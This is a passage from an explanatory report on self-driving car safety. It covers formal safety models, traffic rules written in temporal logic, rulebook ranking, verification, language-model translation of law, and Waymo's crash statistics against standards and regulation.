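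Researchers also disagree about how cautious the model is. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the distances as intentionally conservative and uses shorter ones, closer to the physical limits, to find test situations where a car could avoid a crash but its planner fails to. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye wrote the rules as equations of motion instead of in formal logic, so their consequences can't be derived by logical reasoning. Strauss and Mitsch have since partly answered that objection for following distance.

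Mobileye does not now present a model of good planning as sufficient by itself, and may never have done so. AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises a later Mobileye paper as setting two requirements. The car must be statistically at least as safe as human drivers, and it must avoid unreasonable risks, with the developer disclosing which risks it considers unreasonable.

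### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

Nvidia published a similar model in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which makes much the same promise as Mobileye. According to the paper, a car cannot guarantee safety, because that also depends on what others do, but it can guarantee that it won't contribute to an unsafe situation.

In this model, each road user has a safety procedure, usually braking. The software calculates the space each would sweep through during that procedure and acts before those spaces overlap. *Planning Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ng and Fenton, 2019) describes the model as an independent supervisor of the main planner, so it works as a filter.

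The two models differ mainly in how they handle direction. RSS normally separates movement along the lane from movement across it, and needs additional definitions for places without lanes. Safety Force Field considers braking and steering together, according to VentureBeat's *Nvidia's Safety Force Field is mathematically designed to prevent autonomous vehicle crashes*. NVIDIA presents this as an advantage in parking lots and on roads without lane markings, where "sideways" has no clear meaning. Safety Force Field also adds margins for reaction time and for errors and delays elsewhere in the car's software. These margins raise the same problem as bmax, because someone has to decide how large an error to allow for.

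Mobileye accused Nvidia of imitation in *Innovation Requires Originality*, after Nvidia had discussed a partnership with it and backed out. Whether or not the accusation is fair, both companies chose to promise how their own cars would behave because neither could promise anything about other drivers.

### A standard for the assumptions

In April 2022, IEEE, an international association of engineers, published the standard IEEE 2846 to get developers to agree on what a car should assume about other road users. The standard sets out a minimum list of assumptions about how those users may reasonably behave in common driving situations. Developers must consider these assumptions in any safety model, but the standard does not require RSS or any other particular model. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) shows that the assumptions concern physical motion and cover pedestrians and cyclists as well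 as vehicles.

When one car follows another, a developer using the standard would consider how hard the front car might brake, but choosing the number is a separate task. IEEE (2024) published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to find suitable values, update them as a situation develops and check the results. IEEE has also approved IEEE 2846a-2025, an amendment to the main standard.

So two developers could both follow the standard, but if one assumes 8 m/s² for the front car's braking and the other assumes 10, their cars will keep distances of 61.6 and 69.4 metres in the same traffic. Regulators have not set these values for developers, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped in 2017 that they would. IEEE also excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car could therefore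 meet IEEE 2846 and still drive into a closed freeway lane because its software had classified the lane as open.

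## Traffic law written in logic

A car that obeys Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can still run a red light at an empty junction. To rule that out, engineers have to write traffic law in a form that a computer can check. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff did this for part of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that many countries base their own traffic law on. Their motive was liability, and they argued that nobody can hold a car responsible for a collision if engineers can prove that it always meets the legal requirements.

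### Why traffic law is hard to program

Traffic rules are meant for people and leave much to their judgement. In *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law*, Prakken (2017) examined Dutch law for features that have long been difficult to handle in legal software, such as exceptions, vague terms and conflicting rules.

Some of the vagueness in traffic law serves a purpose, because courts must be able to judge cases on incomplete evidence (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020, *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*). A judge can decide afterwards whether a driver kept a "sufficient" distance, but a self-driving car needs a specific distance in advance.

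*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 rules that German courts have derived from the solid white line, which looks like one of the simplest traffic rules to program. A driver may not cross the line to overtake, to turn into a driveway, or even to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. But properly stowed cargo may stick out over it if the load would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. Drivers may generally cross the line if it marks the edge of the carriageway. One rule allows crossing "in exceptional cases" without defining them, so a programmer would have to decide what those are.

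Traffic law also varies by place and changes over time, so a car needs the right version for each city and date. Some rules leave the decision to a person at the scene. For example, China's traffic regulations tell drivers to obey the staff at a ferry crossing. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) found this rule too vague to express formally.

### A stop sign in temporal logic

Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false at one moment. A stop sign also involves order and duration, because the car must stop first, for long enough, and only then go. Temporal logic adds operators for this:

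- G: always, from now on
- F: at some future moment
- O: at some earlier moment (once)
- U: one thing holds until another happens

In metric temporal logic, an operator can carry a time interval, so G[0,3] means "throughout the next three seconds". Linear temporal logic has no such intervals, which is why *TR2MTL* (2024) calls it unsuitable for rules about duration.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used metric temporal logic for German junctions. With shortened names, their rule for stop signs is

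G( (pass ∧ sign ∧ ¬light) ⇒ O( G[0,3] (line ∧ still) ) )

The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "implies". The names mean:

- pass: the car is crossing the stop line at this moment
- sign: a stop sign applies to its lane
- light: a working traffic light controls the junction
- line: the stop line is less than one metre ahead
- still: the car's speed is at most 0.1 m/s

In words, before the car crosses the line at a stop sign without a working traffic light, it must first have stood still for three seconds less than a metre before the line. Maierhofer and colleagues chose the three seconds, the metre and the 0.1 m/s themselves.

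The operator O covers everything since the start of the recording, so a proper stop at the first stop sign would also satisfy the rule at every later one. This does not affect the 2022 tests, which assume that each recording contains a single junction, but a car would be allowed to skip later stops if a programmer copied the formula without that assumption.

The notation is also good at separating rules that sound alike. The two rules for a police officer's stop signal compared earlier, "stay stopped while an officer signals" and "stay stopped until an officer releases you", look like this:

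- G( signal ⇒ still )
- G( signal ⇒ (still U released) )

As usually defined, U requires the release to come eventually, so a car that waits forever for an officer who has left breaks the second rule. The 2022 rules leave out officers' signals, pedestrians, cyclists and buses.

### Checking a recorded drive

To check a drive, a program works out at each time step which of the basic statements are true, then evaluates the formula. Here are some invented drives past a stop sign:

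| What the car does | Result |
|---|---|
| Stops 0.6 m before the line for 3.4 seconds | Passes |
| Stops 0.6 m before the line for 1.5 seconds | Fails |
| Stops 2 m before the line for 5 seconds, then goes | Fails |
| Crawls over the line at 0.4 m/s | Fails |

Few police officers would fine the third driver, who fails only because somebody had to choose a distance and chose one metre.

A simple pass or fail also hides how close the car came. Signal temporal logic, which Sun and colleagues used, can produce a number instead. For the rule "speed is always below 80 km/h", the margin at each moment is 80 minus the speed, and the margin for the whole drive is the lowest of these. A car that reaches 85 km/h scores −5. The other operators follow the same idea:

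- always: the lowest margin over the period
- at some moment: the highest margin over the period
- A and B: the lower of the two margins
- A or B: the higher of the two
- not A: the margin with its sign reversed

At the stop sign, the margin for standing still is 0.1 minus the speed in metres per second. The crawling car scores −0.3 on this condition. A Tesla going through at 5.6 mph, the upper limit for its old rolling stop, would score −2.4. A planner can use these scores to choose the smaller breach, and a tester can use them to search for worse breaches. But the full rule also contains a distance, so its score is the lower of a margin in metres and a margin in metres per second. Engineers have to decide how to scale the two margins before that comparison makes sense.

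### How human drivers score

In the 2020 study, Maierhofer and colleagues took rules for German motorways from the statute, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They restated each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, then turned it into a formula. They tested the formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 37 per cent of the vehicles obeyed every rule tested, about 63 per cent kept a safe distance, and 78 per cent kept to the speed limit.

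Here too, the numbers used to define the terms had a large effect. "Congestion" meant at least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less. A "safe distance" assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and nearly equal braking, so two cars travelling at 25 m/s needed a gap of only about 9 metres. The worked example for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gave 61.6 metres at the same speed. Both formulas are reasonable translations of "keep a safe distance", but a car could satisfy one while badly violating the other.

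About 90 per cent of recorded vehicles at junctions satisfied the stop-sign formula, but most of them never passed a stop sign. They counted as compliant because an "if … then" rule is satisfied whenever the "if" part is false. If 20 of 100 vehicles come to a stop sign and ten of those roll through, the compliance rate is 90 per cent, although only half the drivers who had to stop did so. Maierhofer and colleagues found that the offenders typically rolled past slowly, or stopped on the line or just beyond it.

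A compliance rate for a self-driving car should therefore be reported with the number of times the rule applied. That number is missing from the public record on Waymo and school buses.

### Ranking the rules

Writing traffic rules as formulas does not settle what a car should do when two of them conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formal rules in a computer model to find such conflicts in advance. Such a model might have exposed the conflict between yielding and staying put that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses, if it had included the possibility of a wrong prediction about the bus.

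Once engineers know that rules conflict, they need to decide which takes precedence. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a way to rank rules, called a rulebook, for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse breaches. For a speed limit, the number could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed.

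The developer then ranks the rules in a partial order, which means that some pairs can be left unranked. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less than y does.

Censi and colleagues work through an obstacle much like the stopped truck described earlier. Say that a broken-down vehicle blocks part of the lane, and that the line beside it is solid. The car has four plans, listed from the shortest path to the longest:

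| Plan | Stays blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the vehicle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: cross the line and swing wider | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the developer ranks "do not stay blocked" highest and "take a short path" lowest, with the other two rules in between and unranked against each other.

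1. B, C and D all beat A, because they do better on the top rule.
2. C beats D, because they differ only in length and C is shorter.
3. B and C remain incomparable. B is too close and C crosses the line, and the rulebook does not say which is worse.

The developer has to settle the third point. The planner for nuTonomy's research car produced a path that crossed the line when keeping clearance ranked above not crossing it, and a path that squeezed past without crossing when the ranking was reversed.

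If the broken-down vehicle fills the whole lane, plan B is impossible and the car crosses the solid line under both rankings, because being blocked still ranks as the worst outcome. To make the car obey the law and wait, the developer must rank crossing the line as worse than being blocked.

### Strict ranking or weighted penalties

If the developer ranks all the rules in a single order, the planner can compare plans on the highest-ranked rule first and use the next rule only to break a tie. Researchers call this minimum-violation planning. The planner builds a graph of possible path segments, adds up each path's breaches rule by rule, and keeps the path whose breaches are least serious under the ranking.

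Such a planner always returns a plan, even when every option breaks a rule, so the car is not left without one, as it can be under a hard constraint. Even the top rule is therefore not a hard constraint, because the car will break it if every alternative breaks it more.

The weighted penalties in the earlier truck example treated crossing the line as equal to five minutes of waiting. A strict ranking allows no such trade-off. A car that ranks staying behind the line above avoiding delay will wait all day, while one with the opposite ranking will cross to save one second. A sensible driver would do neither, and in this case a weight probably comes closer to what that driver would do. Strict ranking is better where no amount of one thing should outweigh another, since it prevents delay and discomfort from ever adding up to more than an injury.

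Strict ranking can also make a car break a rule for a trivial gain. If clearance ranks above not crossing a solid line, and more clearance is always better, one extra centimetre justifies crossing the line. Censi and colleagues avoid this by counting only the shortfall below a minimum distance, so space beyond the minimum makes no difference. They also allow developers to combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum. A practical rulebook can therefore rank groups of rules strictly while allowing trade-offs within each group.

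The hardest choices concern collisions. In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres in front of the car, one in each lane, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit more slowly. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it would hit the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed. A company worried about liability might well prefer the second ranking, but the people in both vehicles might prefer the slower collision.

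Censi and colleagues think public regulation rather than engineers should set the priorities that concern safety and liability. The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Their sketch for an urban taxi puts human safety at the top and comfort and progress towards the destination near the bottom, so the car would fail to reach its destination rather than break a more important rule.

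### Testing Baidu's Apollo against Chinese law

Formal rules can also serve as a test of somebody else's software. LawBreaker, the system that Sun and colleagues built in 2022, searched for ways to make Baidu's Apollo break the law in a simulator. It worked like this:

1. It took a law written as a formula and derived the different ways to break it. At a yellow light, for example, a car can fail to stop when it has room, or fail to clear the junction when it is already on the line.
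2. It generated 20 random traffic scenes and let Apollo drive through them.
3. It calculated how close each drive came to each kind of breach.
4. It combined and altered the most promising scenes to make 20 new ones, and repeated this for 20 generations.

Of the 24 laws tested, Apollo 6.0 broke 14 and the older Apollo 5.0 broke 12 of the same ones. An accident also occurred in 173 test cases. Apollo hesitated at a yellow light and then crossed on red, and it drove fast in heavy rain or fog. In one case it planned an odd route and kept looping without reaching its destination, much like the Waymo in Scottsdale.

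In a typical junction scene, the search found 25 of 82 possible kinds of breach in Apollo 6.0, only slightly more than the 21 found with purely random scenes, so breaches were evidently not hard to find. Sun and colleagues attribute the newer version's worse record to its deep learning model, which drove more aggressively.

The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of all obstacles, so poor detection of other road users does not explain the results. Most of the failures probably occurred at the fourth step of the assumption, that the planner always obeys the rule. Delays between the simulator and the driving software may have caused a few, although Sun and colleagues repeated each case at least three times.

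Some of the "violations" are doubtful for another reason. The Chinese regulation allows vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires a car with a clear path to start moving within two time steps. A car that starts later fails the test without breaking the rule the formula is meant to translate.

These versions of Apollo date from 2019 and 2020 and are a poor guide to Baidu's robotaxis today. In a more recent test with real vehicles, described in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) put a legal monitor in the boot of each of 20 self-driving cars at a Chinese competition for research institutions. The cars drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic. Seventeen of the 20 crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to yield to road users such as ambulances or pedestrians at crossings. The organisers had designed the 15 scenes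 to provoke violations, and these were research systems, so the rates do not apply to commercial taxis. They do suggest that developers cannot assume a self-driving system will obey lane markings.

### Checking each plan before the car drives it

Tests like these cannot cover every situation. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, proposes checking each planned trajectory while the car is driving. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) applies the idea to city traffic. Its goal is "legal safety", meaning the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules.

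The check runs in a loop:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The verifier calculates all the places that each other road user could lawfully reach over the next few seconds.
3. It adds a fallback to the end of the trajectory, usually braking to a stop in a safe place.
4. If the car's path and fallback never overlap those places, the car may drive the first part of the plan.
5. If they do overlap, the car carries out the fallback that it verified in the previous round.

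The car always has a verified escape maneuver because each step starts and ends in a safe state, which is also why the distance proof works.

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. When it is 10 metres from the junction, it must start braking unless the verifier has approved the crossing. Crossing means driving 25 metres, which takes 2.5 seconds. Another car is 40 metres away on the side road, where the limit is 14 m/s. If its driver obeys the limit, that car needs at least about 2.9 seconds to arrive, so the verifier approves the crossing.

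But if that driver is already at the limit and accelerates at 4 m/s², the other car covers 47 metres in 2.5 seconds and gets there first. The verified car might then be in a crash that it did not "cause". This is a realistic possibility, since more than a fifth of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings were speeding. A verifier can allow for higher speeds, but the more misbehaviour it allows for, the more often the car will wait at a junction for a gap. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014), which demonstrated an earlier version in a real car, likewise limits the guarantee to the behaviour and errors it modelled.

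Avoiding collisions is only part of obeying the law. In the design in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), one check covers traffic rules and physical limits, and another covers the fallback.

All this takes computing time, which grows with the number of road users nearby. A planner that makes 20 plans a second leaves 50 milliseconds for each check. The method in Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* starts with a coarse calculation that overestimates the area other road users could occupy, then refines it if time remains. When time runs out, the car errs on the side of braking. This keeps the guarantee, but in the busiest traffic the car may brake for dangers that a longer calculation would have ruled out.

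### Letting language models translate the law

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and experts must revise them whenever the law changes, so researchers have turned to language models. *TR2MTL* used them to convert German and Vienna Convention rules into metric temporal logic. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes another system that looks up the local rules for the car's situation as it drives.

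Zin and colleagues measured how often such translations are right. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the 20 German rules on the solid white line and asked for code in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Experts judged the results by hand:

| Method | Correct rules out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Rules first rewritten in simplified English, with examples | 11 |
| Original wording, with examples | 12 |
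| Instructions to identify the parts of the rule and describe the scene first | 15 |

Twenty rules are too few to be confident that the third method is better. All three methods failed on the same three rules. One of these forbids starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and the code did not connect the ban to the narrow lane.

Other mistakes were as small as writing "and" instead of "or". The model tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. It often captured exceptions within a rule, but did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

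Jian and colleagues instead trained a small model to match each of 310 provisions of Chinese law to the road situations in which it applies. The model found 95 per cent of the correct situations, but about a quarter of those it selected were wrong. A car using these matches would rarely miss a relevant law but would fairly often apply an irrelevant one, such as a junction rule where there is no junction. The system then wrote out what the car must and must not do. Its wording scored 0.73 and 0.77 for overlap with the experts' version, where 1 is a perfect match, while the best competing methods scored below 0.4. However, overlap in wording is a weak measure of legal accuracy, because leaving out "not" would reverse a rule but barely change the score.

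GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but they would need to make very few. If a car needs 200 rules and each translation has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 200 are right is about 13 per cent. Human reviewers will catch some of the remaining mistakes, particularly if the model also explains its translation in plain language, as the third method requires.

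Better models will not settle questions the law leaves open. When GPT-4.1 translated a rule about safe distance, it wrote a condition called "safe distance" and gave no number. Zin and colleagues count this as a limitation, but the translation was arguably faithful, since the rule contains no number. If a stronger model filled in 9 metres or 61.6 metres, that number would be a legal decision that no court or legislature has approved.

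### What the formulas take as given

Every formula is built from basic statements such as "a stop sign applies" or "the line is less than a metre ahead", which a moving car has to get from its map and sensors. Engineers can allow for small errors by requiring a numerical margin larger than the expected error. If a car stops 0.6 metres before the line, it meets the one-metre condition with 0.4 metres to spare, so a position error of 0.2 metres cannot change the result. If it stops at 0.9 metres, the margin is only 0.1 metres and the same error could change the result.

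A margin does not help when the software misses the sign completely, as Waymo's software missed some freeway closures. A monitor that uses the car's own perception then evaluates the "if" part of the rule as false and records full compliance as the car drives through. To catch the violation, the monitor needs an independent source, such as a verified map or a roadside camera.

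## Testing, safety cases and approval

A logical formula for stopping at a stop sign covers only one part of a car's behaviour, but regulators have to judge the whole system, including its cameras, maps, remote staff and future software updates. The most obvious evidence of safety is a long record of driving without serious failures.

### How many miles are enough

If failures happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

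e^(−r × n)

This chance drops to 5 per cent when r × n reaches about 3. So if a car has driven n miles without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is at most about 3/n.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this kind of calculation to road deaths. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

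One death raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the fleet then needs to drive 435 million miles. A car twice as safe as the human average would probably fail the original test, because it would still cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and has only a 22 per cent chance of causing none. For a car ten times as safe, the chance is 74 per cent.

Passing the test would show only that the car is no worse than the average driver. Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

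In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher objects that this reasoning ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before the first mile, and driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. Suppose engineers see a 90 per cent chance that a car is ten times as safe as a human driver and a 10 per cent chance that it is twice as dangerous. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance that it is more dangerous falls to about 4 per cent. If they had started at 50 per cent, it would still be 26 per cent. The conclusion that the same mileage justifies therefore depends heavily on how good the earlier evidence was. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

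### Why an update or a new city weakens the record

The 3/n calculation assumes that the car stays the same for all n miles. Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence about the updated car, since most of the software is usually unchanged, but the mileage alone doesn't show how strong that evidence is. Waymo had already driven many millions of miles when one release made its cars more likely to pass stopped school buses.

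A bad release can also go unnoticed in pooled figures. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and a new release doubles that rate. The next five million miles would bring about seven crashes instead of three or four, but the fleet's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68. An analyst who looked at the new release separately still could not be sure that it was worse, because the old release would have seven or more crashes over the same distance about one time in twenty.

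Waymo pools its software releases in the crash comparison on its safety data page. It does this because dividing the miles into smaller groups would leave too few crashes in each for a firm result, and recent miles make up most of the total anyway. This reasoning is sound, but the comparison only measures the crash record of Waymo's service so far. Waymo relies on separate checks before each release.

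A safety record may also not carry over to a new city. Waymo estimates that in the areas where its cars drive, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Its cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers, but the reduction ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence of how safely the cars would drive during a winter in Denver, where Waymo is preparing to operate.

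### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. It counts crashes, regardless of who was at fault, from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and total mileage from the same areas, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

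These approximate counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

The top row is based on only three crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, which is still very large. Waymo also needs a police report to count a crash in that row, and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get one in time.

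The injury figure includes a correction for the about 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag figure is also 82 per cent and has no such correction, so the correction cannot explain the result.

In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. This is the difference between 1,024 expected crashes and 183 actual ones, assuming one injured person per crash. Nobody can identify these people, and the estimate depends on the benchmark for human drivers used to calculate the expected crashes.

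Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles for one to be statistically significant. Its mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that number applies only to a fleet with no deaths, compared with a national average that includes freeways and country roads.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. These reports include contacts too trivial for an ordinary driver to mention to the police, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 159 of the 736 crashes met that standard, even with doubtful cases included, and 64 of the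 159 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer (with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent). Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40 per cent less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

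The study supports Waymo's main claim using a different method, though it still relies on the company for mileage. Its data end before Waymo opened its freeway service and before the release that affected school buses. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

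In San Francisco, Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put human drivers there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which would raise 1.27 to about 1.87. Much of the rest is probably because the IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the crowded districts its taxis serve. Waymo's choice is reasonable, because those streets are more dangerous for everyone. But its current rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below its own benchmark and would be only 64 per cent below a benchmark of 1.87.

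The injury figures are also biased because nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Airbag counts avoid most of this bias, which is a good reason to prefer them.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall, and 86 and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent car models.

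Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that such drivers cover 10 per cent of the miles and have half of the crashes. The other drivers would then have about 2.3 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for all drivers. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would be 43 per cent lower than that of these more careful drivers, a smaller advantage than it has over the average for all drivers.

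### What crash rates leave out

A low crash rate is weak evidence that a car follows any particular rule, because most violations do not end in a crash. Waymo's 24 known entries into closed freeway lanes caused no collisions. Waymo's comparison would have left out any such collisions anyway, because it covers only surface streets. If one in a thousand illegal passes of a school bus injured a child, 34 passes would cause 0.03 injuries on average, so the crash record would almost certainly show no injuries from them.

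A car can also add to the crash rate without breaking a rule, for example when another driver hits it while it waits at a red light. About half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and in the IIHS data the Waymo was usually the car in front.

Evidence about whether a fleet obeys a single rule can be collected much faster than evidence about deaths, which takes hundreds of millions of miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet breaks the school bus law in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, a company needs 30,000 encounters without a violation. A fleet that met 3,000 stopped buses a week would reach that number in ten weeks. But somebody has to identify the encounters and violations without relying on the software under test, perhaps with the cameras on the buses.

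### Scenario tests and simulation

Scenario testing lets developers study rare situations without waiting for them to occur on the road. They describe a situation, vary its details and examine how the car responds. A scenario in which another driver cuts in might have five details to vary: the speed of each car, the gap between them, the angle of the cut-in and the grip of the road. With ten values for each, there are 100,000 versions. Developers can run all of them in a simulator but only a small selection on a test track.

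Engineers can turn the results into an estimate for the road. If the car fails in 2 per cent of simulated cut-ins with a very short gap, and such cut-ins happen once every 50,000 miles, it should fail this way about once every 2.5 million miles. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulator is and how accurately engineers know the frequency of short cut-ins.

Perception is the hardest part to simulate realistically. Many simulators, including the one used to test Baidu's Apollo against Chinese law, give the planner the true position of every road user, so developers cannot find out whether the car would have missed one. Others generate artificial camera and lidar data, which may lack the glare or dirt that interferes with sensors on a real street. Developers can check a simulator by staging some of the same scenarios on a track and comparing the results.

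Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also compares its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger, which is a more demanding standard than the average driver.

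No matter how many versions of a scenario a company runs, it tests only situations that somebody thought to include or a search program found. A scenario library could contain a stopped school bus and a public bus that needs to get past, but still lack the combination that makes two rules conflict.

### How a safety case works

A safety case combines the different kinds of evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, defines it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

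Here is how part of one might look for the claim that a car will not pass a school bus with active signals. It uses the five steps of the popular assumption:

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule matches the law | Legal review for each state | Different laws on divided roads |
| The car recognises active signals | Recordings of many bus models in varied light | A new type of lamp |
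| Waiting outranks every competing aim | Tests of each pair of rules | A rule added later |
| The planner always obeys the rule | A formal proof or many simulated runs | A coding error outside the part tested |
| Nobody can falsify the inputs | Attempts by security experts to break in | A forged answer from remote assistance |

A reviewer can challenge each row of the table separately, which is much harder with a single crash rate. A safety case can also go out of date, since a new prediction method can undermine the third row, as it did at Waymo.

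Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a version of its system is ready, and uses the crash comparison to check afterwards. The safety case mainly claims the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is weaker than claiming that the car never breaks a traffic law. The release that led to the school bus recall presumably passed Waymo's approval process. A company that writes its own safety case may overlook evidence against it, so its value depends largely on how freely outsiders can examine and reject it.

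### What the engineering standards cover

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their software. For example, a failed chip could stop the brakes from responding. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in situations where it could occur, and how easily someone could bring the car under control. The worst ratings require the strictest development methods. Hazards in a driverless car usually rate badly on control because no driver can step in.

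A car can also be dangerous when nothing has broken. Its camera may work as designed and still miss a row of cones, or its designers may have failed to foresee a conflict between two rules. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for situations that trigger such weaknesses, reduce the known risks, and test for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo's failures at school buses and closed lanes fit this standard better than they fit ISO 26262.

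UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole. It lists topics the case must address, from perception and maps to maintenance and passenger behaviour, and requires independent assessment. Koopman, who has criticised Waymo's quick fixes, was its main author. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a road test. A developer with a good argument that the risk was acceptable could follow all three standards and still sell a car that sometimes breaks a traffic rule.

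### The United States: certify first, recall later

American carmakers certify their own new vehicles as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA does not approve the vehicles in advance. The standards cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights, but none tests whether an automated driving system (ADS) can drive lawfully. If a defect appears later, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall.

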